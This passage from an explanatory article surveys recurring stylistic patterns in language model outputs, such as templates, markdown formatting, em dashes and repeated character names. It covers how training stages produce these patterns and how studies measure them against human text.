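# Recurring patterns in language model outputs: long answers, qualifications, refusals and derailments, and how training produces them

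## What counts as a structural regularity, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. People who use them for a while start to recognise patterns in their writing, such as bulleted lists, closing offers of more help, and stock sentences for declining requests.

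A structural regularity is a form that recurs across outputs whose content differs. For example, a model might end an answer about Paris and an answer about plumbing with the same offer to go into more detail. Repeatedly giving the correct answer that Paris is the capital of France doesn't count, because that repeats content rather than form.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give a version of this that a computer can apply. A function $f$ replaces the tokens in a sequence $T$ with something more abstract, and a template is any stretch of $f(T)$ that occurs at least $\tau$ times, where the researcher picks $\tau$. They use an $f$ that replaces each word with its grammatical category. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become the same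 string (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun), though they share only one word.

The function $f$ need not use grammatical categories, and different choices of $f$ give four levels at which a form can recur. If $f$ leaves the words unchanged, the recurring unit is a word choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, as part of a growing use of creature metaphors. If $f$ replaces words with their grammatical categories, the unit is a sentence pattern. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B, a small open model, summarise film reviews, the sequence verb, article, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun (as in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience") appeared 103 times in 500 summaries. If $f$ replaces each paragraph with its function, the unit is the layout of a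 whole answer. At the coarsest level, $f$ records only whether the model answered or declined.

The levels interact. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the standing instructions that the company places before conversations in its Claude app. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 forbids bullet points when the model declines a task, so the decision to decline affects the layout of the response.

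The forms also fall into three groups by what they do to a passage. Some extend it, such as a list where a sentence would be enough, or a summary of what the reader has just read. Others qualify it, such as a hedge ("may"), a caveat, or a corrective framing ("not X but Y"). Refusals are closest to this second group, although they withhold the answer altogether. The rest derail the passage, as when a model repeats one line endlessly or drifts to another subject.

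### An invented example

Suppose someone types "How often should I water a basil plant?" (Everything quoted in this example is made up.) A base model, whose only training is to predict the next token of a large text corpus, has no particular reason to treat the line as a request. It might carry on as if the line were the title of a forum post:

> I got one from the supermarket on Saturday and the bottom leaves are already yellow. It's on the kitchen windowsill. 3 replies. Same thing happened to mine, I think I drowned it. Related: Why is my rosemary brown? Can you freeze fresh mint?

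A chat assistant would more typically produce something like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening | Great question! Basil likes steady moisture, but its roots rot easily. |
| Headed list | **Watering basics** 1. Push a finger into the soil and water when the top feels dry. 2. Water the soil, not the leaves. 3. Empty the saucer afterwards. |
| Caveat | Keep in mind that the right amount may vary with pot size, light and season. |
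| Summary | In short, let the top of the soil dry out between waterings. |
| Offer of further help | Would you like some tips on pruning as well? |

The list, the summary and the offer make the answer longer, and the caveat qualifies it. The summary repeats the first item of the list. If the topic were car tyres instead of basil, all five parts could stay in the same order with different nouns. The forum text derails when it reaches rosemary and mint, at least for the person with the basil.

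*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The text names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and a few lines later mentions an international convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives two sentences about Bush and stops, with no list, caveat or offer of further help.

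Post-training can remove formatting as well as add it. In a small test with ten essay topics, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 markdown features (the typed codes for headings, bold text and lists) in essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 5 in essays by the instruction-tuned version. The test covered only one small model, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### How the next token comes about

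At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, first sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one.

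A model might begin an answer with "Sure" (60%), "Yes" (30%) or "Well" (10%). At temperature 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and every answer begins with "Sure". Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 excludes "Well". A low temperature can therefore make a moderate tendency look like a fixed formula.

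### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining produces the base model. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, code, papers and other text, and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. This trains the model to produce text that resembles the corpus, in whatever genre the passage belongs to, whether or not that text is helpful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material in "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the model for long documents. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Comparisons between a base model and an assistant are therefore complicated, because the base model may already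 have trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the text to example prompts paired with example answers. Special markers separate the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and the assistant's answer. Training normally scores only the answer, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. It scores how well the model matches the example token by token, so a heading counts in the same way as a fact. According to Lambert, OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. Examples written by a model contain that model's habits, and the new model is trained to reproduce them. Developers also deliberately select examples for their form. *Arcee Trinity Large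 Technical Report* (2026) lists formatting and length among the criteria for filtering its examples.

Preference training works from comparisons. A person, or nowadays often another model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such judgements to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, and the standard formula converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

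$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and only the difference between the scores matters. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually under a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Each answer is rewarded as a whole for resembling what judges pick, so anything that sways judges, including length and layout, can be rewarded. Some developers correct for length. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, lowers the score of over-long answers in proportion to the excess, but only if the score was already positive.

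Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the language model's own probabilities can do the job. The implicit reward of an answer is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy and $\beta$ is a constant. In words, it measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Each step pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest where the current order is wrong. Because only the gap counts, Lambert notes, both probabilities can fall so long as the rejected answer's falls further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability ends up on text that neither answer contained.

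The visible effect can be large. Lambert prints two answers that Tülu 3 70B gave when asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The model gave four paragraphs of prose after SFT. After DPO, it gave two paragraphs and five numbered points with bold headings, followed by headed lists of applications and challenges and a closing paragraph. The information is similar. This is only one illustrative pair, but the DPO already included a control for length.

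Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a correct answer gets a fixed reward and any other answer gets zero. This suits mathematics problems with a known result, or instructions that a program can confirm were followed. Many recipes use an algorithm called GRPO. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, the model produces a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm credits each answer according to how its reward compares with the others'. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A check on a mathematical result doesn't assess style, but the credit covers the entire output, so a phrase that happens to appear in correct solutions can become more likely too. Lambert also lists several small rewards that developers add for form itself, including rewards for placing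 the reasoning between set markers and for staying in one language, and penalties for length.

Models differ in which of these stages they go through, in what order and how often. After base training, Olmo 3 Think goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR once each, in that order. The model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes from SFT straight to RLVR, because answers to all its reinforcement learning prompts can be checked automatically and its developers wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the best outputs of that run, and then reinforcement learning again. Because of such repetition, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training recipe for frontier models as a loop. A loop makes it harder to tell which stage produced a habit, since a phrase that was rewarded in one round can appear in the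 examples the model learns to imitate in the next.

### Habits of the model and effects of its surroundings

A pattern that recurs in a product's answers may come from the wording of the prompt, an instruction in the system prompt, the decoding settings, or a safety filter that runs alongside the model, rather than from the model itself. Changing one of these while holding the rest fixed shows whether it contributes to the pattern.

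*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models reused more grammatical rules from the preceding turn of a conversation than humans did in matched responses. A good part of this overlap seems to come from how much reusable structure the tuned models' answers contain, rather than from imitation of the prompt, because those answers also shared more grammar with an unrelated text than the pretrained models' answers did.

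Evidence on how much decoding settings affect these patterns is mixed. Shaib and colleagues varied temperature and top-p for OLMo-7B and found at least one six-category template in 96 to 98% of its film summaries under every setting, including greedy decoding. For that task, the templates seem to come from the model rather than the decoding settings, although the listed temperatures run only from 0.8 to 0.95. When the model wrote freely from an empty prompt, the share was 71 to 77% with sampling and 100% with greedy decoding. The grammatical strings from greedy decoding compressed to about a seven-hundredth of their size, compared with a sixth or a seventh for sampled ones. That difference is probably weak evidence about the model's usual patterns, because greedy decoding from the same empty prompt produces the same text every time, so the compressed strings were most likely copies. Temperature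 mattered much more in another study. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writing on six dimensions of style, and GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0.

System prompts can create or hide habits in a model's outputs. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 instructs the model to avoid lists in reports unless the user asks for them, to keep answers concise, and to mention that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser when it gives legal or financial information. These instructions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Bullet-point counts from the app therefore reflect both the model and the prompt, and may differ from counts made through the API. The instructions also change between versions. In *What we can learn from Claude's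 Fable 5.1 system prompt*, dbreunig (2026) compared a leaked copy of the prompt with its predecessor and took the differences as a sign that prompts have to be adjusted to each model's quirks. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on language models, concluded in September 2026 that important parts of Claude's prompt remain unpublished, based partly on Claude's own description of its context.

Filters are even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's prompt mentions reminders and warnings that the company may send to the model when a user's message triggers a classifier, a separate program that sorts messages by type. Such a reminder could make the model's answers in the app more cautious, and someone measuring refusal rates there would attribute that caution to the model itself.

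A habit learned in training can look like an effect of the system prompt, as happened with ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. From those figures, the system prompt seems to be the cause. But when OpenAI tracked the word during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, the rate rose by nearly the same proportion either way. The training reward for the Nerdy style had favoured creature words, and the preference had apparently spread to answers where that reward never applied. This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company does not report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it. However, GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned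 the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

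## How are recurring patterns measured?

OpenAI could track "goblin" because people had already noticed the word. Measurement is harder when nobody knows in advance which pattern to look for, though template searches help. It is also harder when the pattern is common in human writing, because a count alone then means little. Comparing the model's output with human text helps in that case. Other measures capture how much a model's answers to a single prompt differ.

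### Part-of-speech templates

To find templates, Shaib and colleagues use a program called a tagger to label each word with one of 36 grammatical categories, then search for recurring sequences of four to eight labels. They set the threshold $\tau$ to suit the size of the collection, and in practice they keep the 100 most common sequences. For the film reviews, the rarest of these appeared four times.

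The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template:

$$\text{template rate} = \frac{\text{texts with at least one template}}{\text{all texts}}$$

If 485 of 500 summaries contain a template, the template rate is 97%. A second measure, templates per token, is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average text length in words. The third is a compression ratio. Shaib and colleagues replace all the words with their part-of-speech tags, join the texts together and compress the result with gzip, a program that saves space by storing repeated strings only once. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. This method doesn't require choosing a template length, but it doesn't show which sequences repeat.

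For the film reviews, the size of the gap between models and humans depends on the measure. On average, 95% of the models' summaries contained a six-category template, compared with 38% of the human texts. But a text needs only one template to count, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. Per token, OLMo-7B and GPT-4o both scored 0.041 (about four templates in a hundred words), almost the same as the human summaries at 0.040, while Llama-3-70B scored 0.151.

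The news data show the effect of length even in human writing. Only 36% of the human-written summaries contained a template, but 98% of the articles they summarised did. The models' news summaries still had around two to three times as many templates per token as the human ones, so length doesn't fully explain the difference between models and people.

Templates also pick up a lot of ordinary grammar, since an English writer can hardly avoid an article followed by an adjective and a noun. They miss patterns that depend on meaning. The tagger gives "may" and "will" the same label, so "it may rain" and "it will rain" are the same sequence, although only the first contains a hedge. A window of eight words is also too short to capture the layout of an answer.

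### Feature rates against a human baseline

The alternative is to fix a list of features beforehand and compare how often models and people use each one. The feature ratio is

$$R(f) = \frac{\text{rate of feature } f \text{ in the model's text}}{\text{rate of } f \text{ in the human baseline}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the human writers do, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often.

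*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) uses the linguist Douglas Biber's list of 66 features, including word length, hedging phrases and several kinds of clause. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared each continuation with the human author's second chunk. This pairing keeps topic and genre fairly constant, unlike a comparison with unrelated human text.

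GPT-4o differed most clearly on features that pack information into nouns and phrases:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she waved" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised us" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" for "develop" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "calm and steady" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

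The effect size (Cohen's *d*) measures the average difference relative to how much the differences vary, so it can rank features differently from the ratio. "That" clauses have a higher ratio than nominalisations but a smaller effect size, probably because "that" clauses are rare and many texts contain none. GPT-4o also used passives that name no agent ("the window was broken") at roughly half the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates than the instruction-tuned versions, and the larger models were no closer than the smaller ones.

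Ratios for single words need more care. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs, so this is a real recurring pattern. The base version of Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human writers, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The instruction-tuned Llama models overused "continuation" partly because their answers sometimes began with a phrase introducing the continuation of the text. A ratio is therefore more informative when reported with the share of texts that contain the feature.

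The models sometimes refused or gave unusable answers, so Reinhart and colleagues kept only the 8,290 texts for which all six models gave a usable one. If refusals were more common for violent or sexual material, the remaining texts underrepresent it. The models' habits persisted even though they had just read 500 words in the target style, which arguably makes the result stronger. But a request for a news report without such a sample might produce different ratios.

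### Do models overuse em dashes?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, applied the ratio to 13 models and 24 features. Each model wrote 1,000 texts at temperature 0.7, in response to 15 prompts such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. The human baseline was a sample of 100,000 documents from the Pile, a large public training corpus. For the two OLMo models, the baseline was 100,000 documents from Dolma, the OLMo family's training corpus. On average, the models used markdown headers at 16,853% of the human rate, numbered lists at 1,949% and em dashes at 18.4%.

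The last figure contradicts what many readers believe. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) calls the em dash an informal hallmark of model-written text and reports that its use has risen in papers on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. The rise is consistent with many authors now using models that favour the dash, but it doesn't show which models they used.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from which models the researchers tested. Ten of Mahapatra's 13 are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and four of those are versions of Llama. GPT-4o-mini, at 129%, is the only model named as exceeding the human rate. If the 18.4% average is a plain mean over the 13 models, GPT-4o-mini accounts for more than half of it, and the other twelve average about 9%. *The Last Fingerprint* counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, 9.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.95 for DeepSeek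 V3, but none for the instruction-tuned Llama models. Mahapatra's sample doesn't include GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V3. Genre probably matters less, since both studies asked their models for expository prose.

The human texts also vary widely. The Pile sample has about 0.38 em dashes per 1,000 tokens and the Dolma sample about 0.74, while the eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing used in *The Last Fingerprint* average 3.23 per 1,000 words. One likely reason for the gap is that the Pile contains code and forum posts as well as edited prose. Most keyboards also have no em dash key, so people typing casually often use one or two hyphens instead, which neither study counts.

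Dividing each model's rate by each baseline gives the following ratios:

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 | Relative to the Pile | Relative to Dolma | Relative to published essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 18 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 24 | 12 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 28 | 14 | 3.3 |

These ratios are rough, because Mahapatra describes the rates both as shares of tokens and as counts per 1,000 words, and a word is often more than one token. Still, GPT-4o-mini overuses em dashes by one baseline and underuses them by the other two. The three models that use em dashes heavily are above the average for all three baselines. But one of the eight human essays had 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, a higher rate than any of those three models, so a high count in a single text is poor evidence that a model wrote it.

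Mahapatra's low average would not count as overuse against a different baseline. The Pile has the lowest human rate of the three, so most of the models' rates would look even lower compared with the other two. The finding is probably right for those 13 models, though several of the most widely used models probably do fit the popular belief.

The average for headers is so high mostly because OLMo-1B-Instruct scored 209,675%, which accounts for about 96% of it. The other twelve models average just under 800%. OLMo's outputs were compared with a sample of Dolma that has fewer than one header in two million tokens, while the Pile sample has one in about 3,000. Measured against the Pile, the same outputs would have had about 2.6 times the human rate. Models do seem to overuse headers, but by a factor closer to eight than to 170.

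Semicolons show the opposite problem. Models used them at 3.2% of the human rate, but the Pile has six times as many semicolons as Dolma, presumably because many programming languages end each statement with one, a use that rarely comes up in writing about remote work.

Ratios for rare phrases are even less stable. "Delve into" averaged 3,660% of its rate in the Pile sample, but it occurred only around 18 times in that sample's roughly 30 million tokens, so the higher rate is still only about one use in 45,000 tokens. "It's worth noting" didn't occur in the sample at all, so the formula divides by zero and gives no ratio. The table lists it as 0%, which makes it look as if the models avoided the phrase.

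Extreme ratios also weaken the study's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Mahapatra averaged the 24 ratios for each model, found no statistically significant difference in any of four pairs, and concluded that post-training doesn't cause the divergence. But OLMo's average rose about thirteenfold, from 8 to 105, and the difference still wasn't significant, because headers alone made up most of the average. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether tuning matters. Reinhart and colleagues, who compared features one at a time in paired texts, found a clear difference.

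### Variety among repeated answers

A model can use every feature as often as people do and still give nearly the same answer each time. Researchers measure this similarity by sampling $K$ answers to one prompt and comparing them.

A common method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Embedding distance is then the average distance over all pairs of answers:

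$$\bar d = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $d$ is usually one minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two points lie in the same direction from the origin. If all the answers are identical, the average is zero.

The average distance between a model's outputs can hide repetition. Suppose a model produces two different texts five times each, and the distance between the two is 1. Of the 45 pairs of outputs, 25 have a distance of 1 and 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 5/9. Ten different texts with a distance of 5/9 between every pair have the same mean, even though the first set contains only two distinct texts.

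The Vendi score handles this case better. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, one first builds a table $S$ of the similarities between all pairs of answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly dissimilar. The score comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $S/K$. These are numbers that add up to one and show how the answers divide among independent directions:

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

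If all $K$ answers are the same, a single eigenvalue equals 1 and the score is 1. If they are all completely dissimilar, each of the $K$ eigenvalues equals $1/K$ and the score is $K$. The score can be read as an effective number of different answers. The model with two texts gets a score of 2. If similarity is one minus distance, the ten moderately different answers get a score of 6.

Both measures depend on the embedding. If it captures subject matter, ten answers about ten topics will look varied even when they all have the same headed list and closing offer. An embedding trained on style would be better for measuring these repeated features.

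Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on three components of diversity: the number of categories in a collection (variety), how evenly the items fall into them (balance), and how different the categories are from each other (disparity). For each component, they built five collections of 10,000 items that differed only in that component, then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Average embedding distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy, which first links the points into a network, did best overall. The real texts in the study varied by Wikipedia topic, so the ranking might not hold for differences of style among ten answers to one prompt.

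Some choices are simple enough to count without an embedding. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied the names that models give to characters in stories, where "Elara" and "Elias" turn up again and again. They used collision probability, the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name. With $N$ characters in total and $c_i$ of them called by name $i$, it is

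$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

In a group of ten characters, say four are called Elara, three Elias, and the others Tom, Priya and Jonas. Picking one character and then another gives $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs. Elara accounts for $4 \times 3 = 12$ matching pairs, Elias for $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the names that occur once for none. The collision probability is therefore 18/90, or 20%. In the actual stories, before any attempt to reduce repetition, it averaged 7.3%, or about one pair in 14.

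The sum can also be split between two groups of names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call a name "known" if at least 2% of a model's usual characters have it, and "emergent" otherwise. If only Elara is known in the example, known names contribute 12/90 and emergent names 6/90. The split shows whether a model that has stopped using one common name has replaced it with another.

Collision probability treats all different names as equally different, so "Elias" is no closer to "Elian" than to "Priya". This is a general weakness of count-based indices, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents similarity-based scores as a remedy. The two approaches agree when exact matches count as 1 and everything else as 0. The Vendi score for the ten characters is then about 4.1, a little below the number of different names, five, because most of the characters are called Elara or Elias.

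### Genre, wording, length and temperature

Human texts also differ from each other, so a gap between model and human samples means little unless we know how much two human samples differ. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* therefore computes its score by dividing the average gap between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive chunks of human text.

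Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, do something similar separately for each register, the linguists' term for the variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as conversation or news. They describe each text by 67 of Biber's features and compare whole collections with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

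The function $k$ gives the similarity of two texts, and the bars mark averages. The first two terms are the average similarity within the human collection and within the model's collection, and the last is the average similarity between the two collections. If both collections follow the same pattern of features, the resulting distance is close to zero. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts, and the distance between them rarely exceeded 0.0025.

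All seven open models that Nieth and colleagues tested were further from the human texts than that, in all five registers. The ranking of the models changed with the register. Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. A single ranking for "human-likeness" would therefore depend on the mix of genres chosen. The models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations almost everywhere, with Qwen's fiction as the exception. This supports Reinhart and colleagues' result with newer models and a different kind of prompt, which described the situation instead of supplying the start of a human text.

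Human writing can also look mechanical when its genre follows a strict form, as medical reviews do. In Shaib and colleagues' data, 83% of human-written medical reviews contained a six-category template, close to the models' average of 88%. Per token, seven of the nine models used fewer templates than the human reviewers did.

The wording of the prompt seems to affect some measures more than others. Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of their instructions for the conversation task. This changed the distances, more so for the smaller models, but did not change the ranking of the models. Formatting is much easier to change. In *The Last Fingerprint*, an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown almost completely removed headers, bullets and bold text from the output of all twelve models, so header counts depend partly on what the prompt allows.

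Dividing by length corrects for the number of chances a feature has to appear, but not for its position in the text. One summary at the end of a 200-word answer has five times the rate of one summary at the end of a 1,000-word answer. Nieth and colleagues avoided unequal lengths by cutting all texts, human and model, at about 400 tokens. This also removed the endings of longer answers, where closing summaries and offers of help would be. They also began each model's answer with a stock phrase starting with "Certainly", so the texts are weak evidence of how the models would have opened. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work which found that length also affects common diversity metrics, which favour short texts.

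Temperature matters most when measuring repeated answers to the same prompt. Under greedy decoding all the answers should be identical, so the Vendi score is 1 for any model. Raising the temperature increases variety so reliably that some researchers have used it to check whether a diversity measure works. The evidence on grammatical features conflicts. Nieth and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and cite a study in which sampling settings had no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. But GPT-3.5-turbo's poor result in the *Benchmark* at temperature 0 suggests that the effect can be large for some models.

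## Which patterns can be traced to the training text?

Template counts and feature ratios describe how a model writes, but not where its patterns come from. The obvious place to look is its training text.

### Why prediction reproduces frequent constructions

Suppose that in the training text, half of the sentences that begin "Tomorrow I will go to the" continue with "gym", 30% with "store", 15% with "hospital" and 5% with something else. The figures come from the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal, interviewed by Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* In pretraining, the average loss for this context is

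$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of each continuation in the text and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. A model that matches the shares exactly has a loss of 1.14. One that gives "gym" 80% and divides the rest in proportion has a loss of 1.37. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for overusing a common word as well as for neglecting it.

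Most contexts never recur word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. For example, film writing often puts two adjectives joined by "and" before a noun. A model that has learned this pattern can better predict the next word, whatever the film. This is probably why models repeat constructions as well as fixed phrases.

If models only imitated their training text, they would use each construction about as often as the text does, and few readers would notice. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke makes this objection to the idea that models simply learned the dash from normal English. The training text can explain a pattern only if it contains the pattern often enough to account for the model's rate. That rate should be compared with text from similar contexts, since a request for a film summary should bring out the habits of film reviewers rather than those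 of every writer in the corpus.

### Templates in OLMo's pretraining data

Most developers don't publish their training text, so tracing studies rely on the few that do, mainly the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. The institute's public search tool, *OLMoTrace* (2025), finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data. It doesn't help with templates, where the words differ each time.

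Shaib and colleagues instead searched for sequences of grammatical categories. They tagged every word with its category in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo-7B's pretraining corpus, and listed the 50,000 most common six-category sequences. The list included 75% of the templates in OLMo's output, but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked far higher by frequency, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

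With 36 categories there are about 2.2 billion possible six-category sequences, so a sequence in the top 50,000 is very common. The other 25% of templates may well occur in Dolma too, just less often. The result is good evidence that most of OLMo's templates are ordinary constructions from its pretraining text and didn't originate in post-training.

This finding is much weaker evidence about why the model repeats the templates so much. A template is a sequence that recurs in the output, and sequences that recur in one body of English tend to be common in others. The same search would probably also find many templates from human film reviews. The paper's abstract describes the lower figure as the rate for human-written text, but the results section describes only the comparison with random sequences.

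OLMo's film summaries averaged 194 words, so the pattern in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience" appeared about once every 940 words. Shaib and colleagues don't report the rate in Dolma for comparison. If Dolma's film reviews use the pattern just as often, the model is matching its corpus, but if they use it half as often, something else has doubled the rate.

They also measured when OLMo learned its templates, using perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for phrases that matched templates and about 500 for random six-word phrases, so the templates were easier to predict long before any post-training. But the test used actual phrases, so it can't separate learning the grammar from learning the common words in them.

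A smaller experiment links grammatical patterns to particular documents. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the first 50 tokens of passages that occur many times in Dolma, then checked how it continued. The model reproduced 5.3% of the continuations word for word and matched the sequence of grammatical categories in 6.4%, including the exact copies. About one passage in 90 therefore kept its grammar while some of its words changed. In one property listing, the model kept the sentence about average industrial rents in a place called Peterson but changed the rent from \$5.94 to \$13.92 per square foot. This links the output to a source much more closely than a high rank in a frequency list does, but the experiment covers only passages that the corpus repeats heavily.

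### Elias and the lighthouse

The tracing results for stories are harder to explain by frequency in the training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story, using five slightly different prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations and "lighthouse". More than half contained "lighthouse", and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

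Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and in the training data of OLMo 3. Some of their rates per million words are:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
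| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The post-training stories come closest to matching the generated ones, but "Elias" is still 46 times as common in the generated stories, and "lighthouse" about 300 times. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (just under 4%) contain any of the 11 words, whereas the four models used at least one in almost nine stories out of ten. A classifier identified the post-training stories, and in a test on equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, a quarter of those it labelled fiction were something else. If the same were true of the post-training stories, and none of the mislabelled texts contained the words, the share would still be only about 5%.

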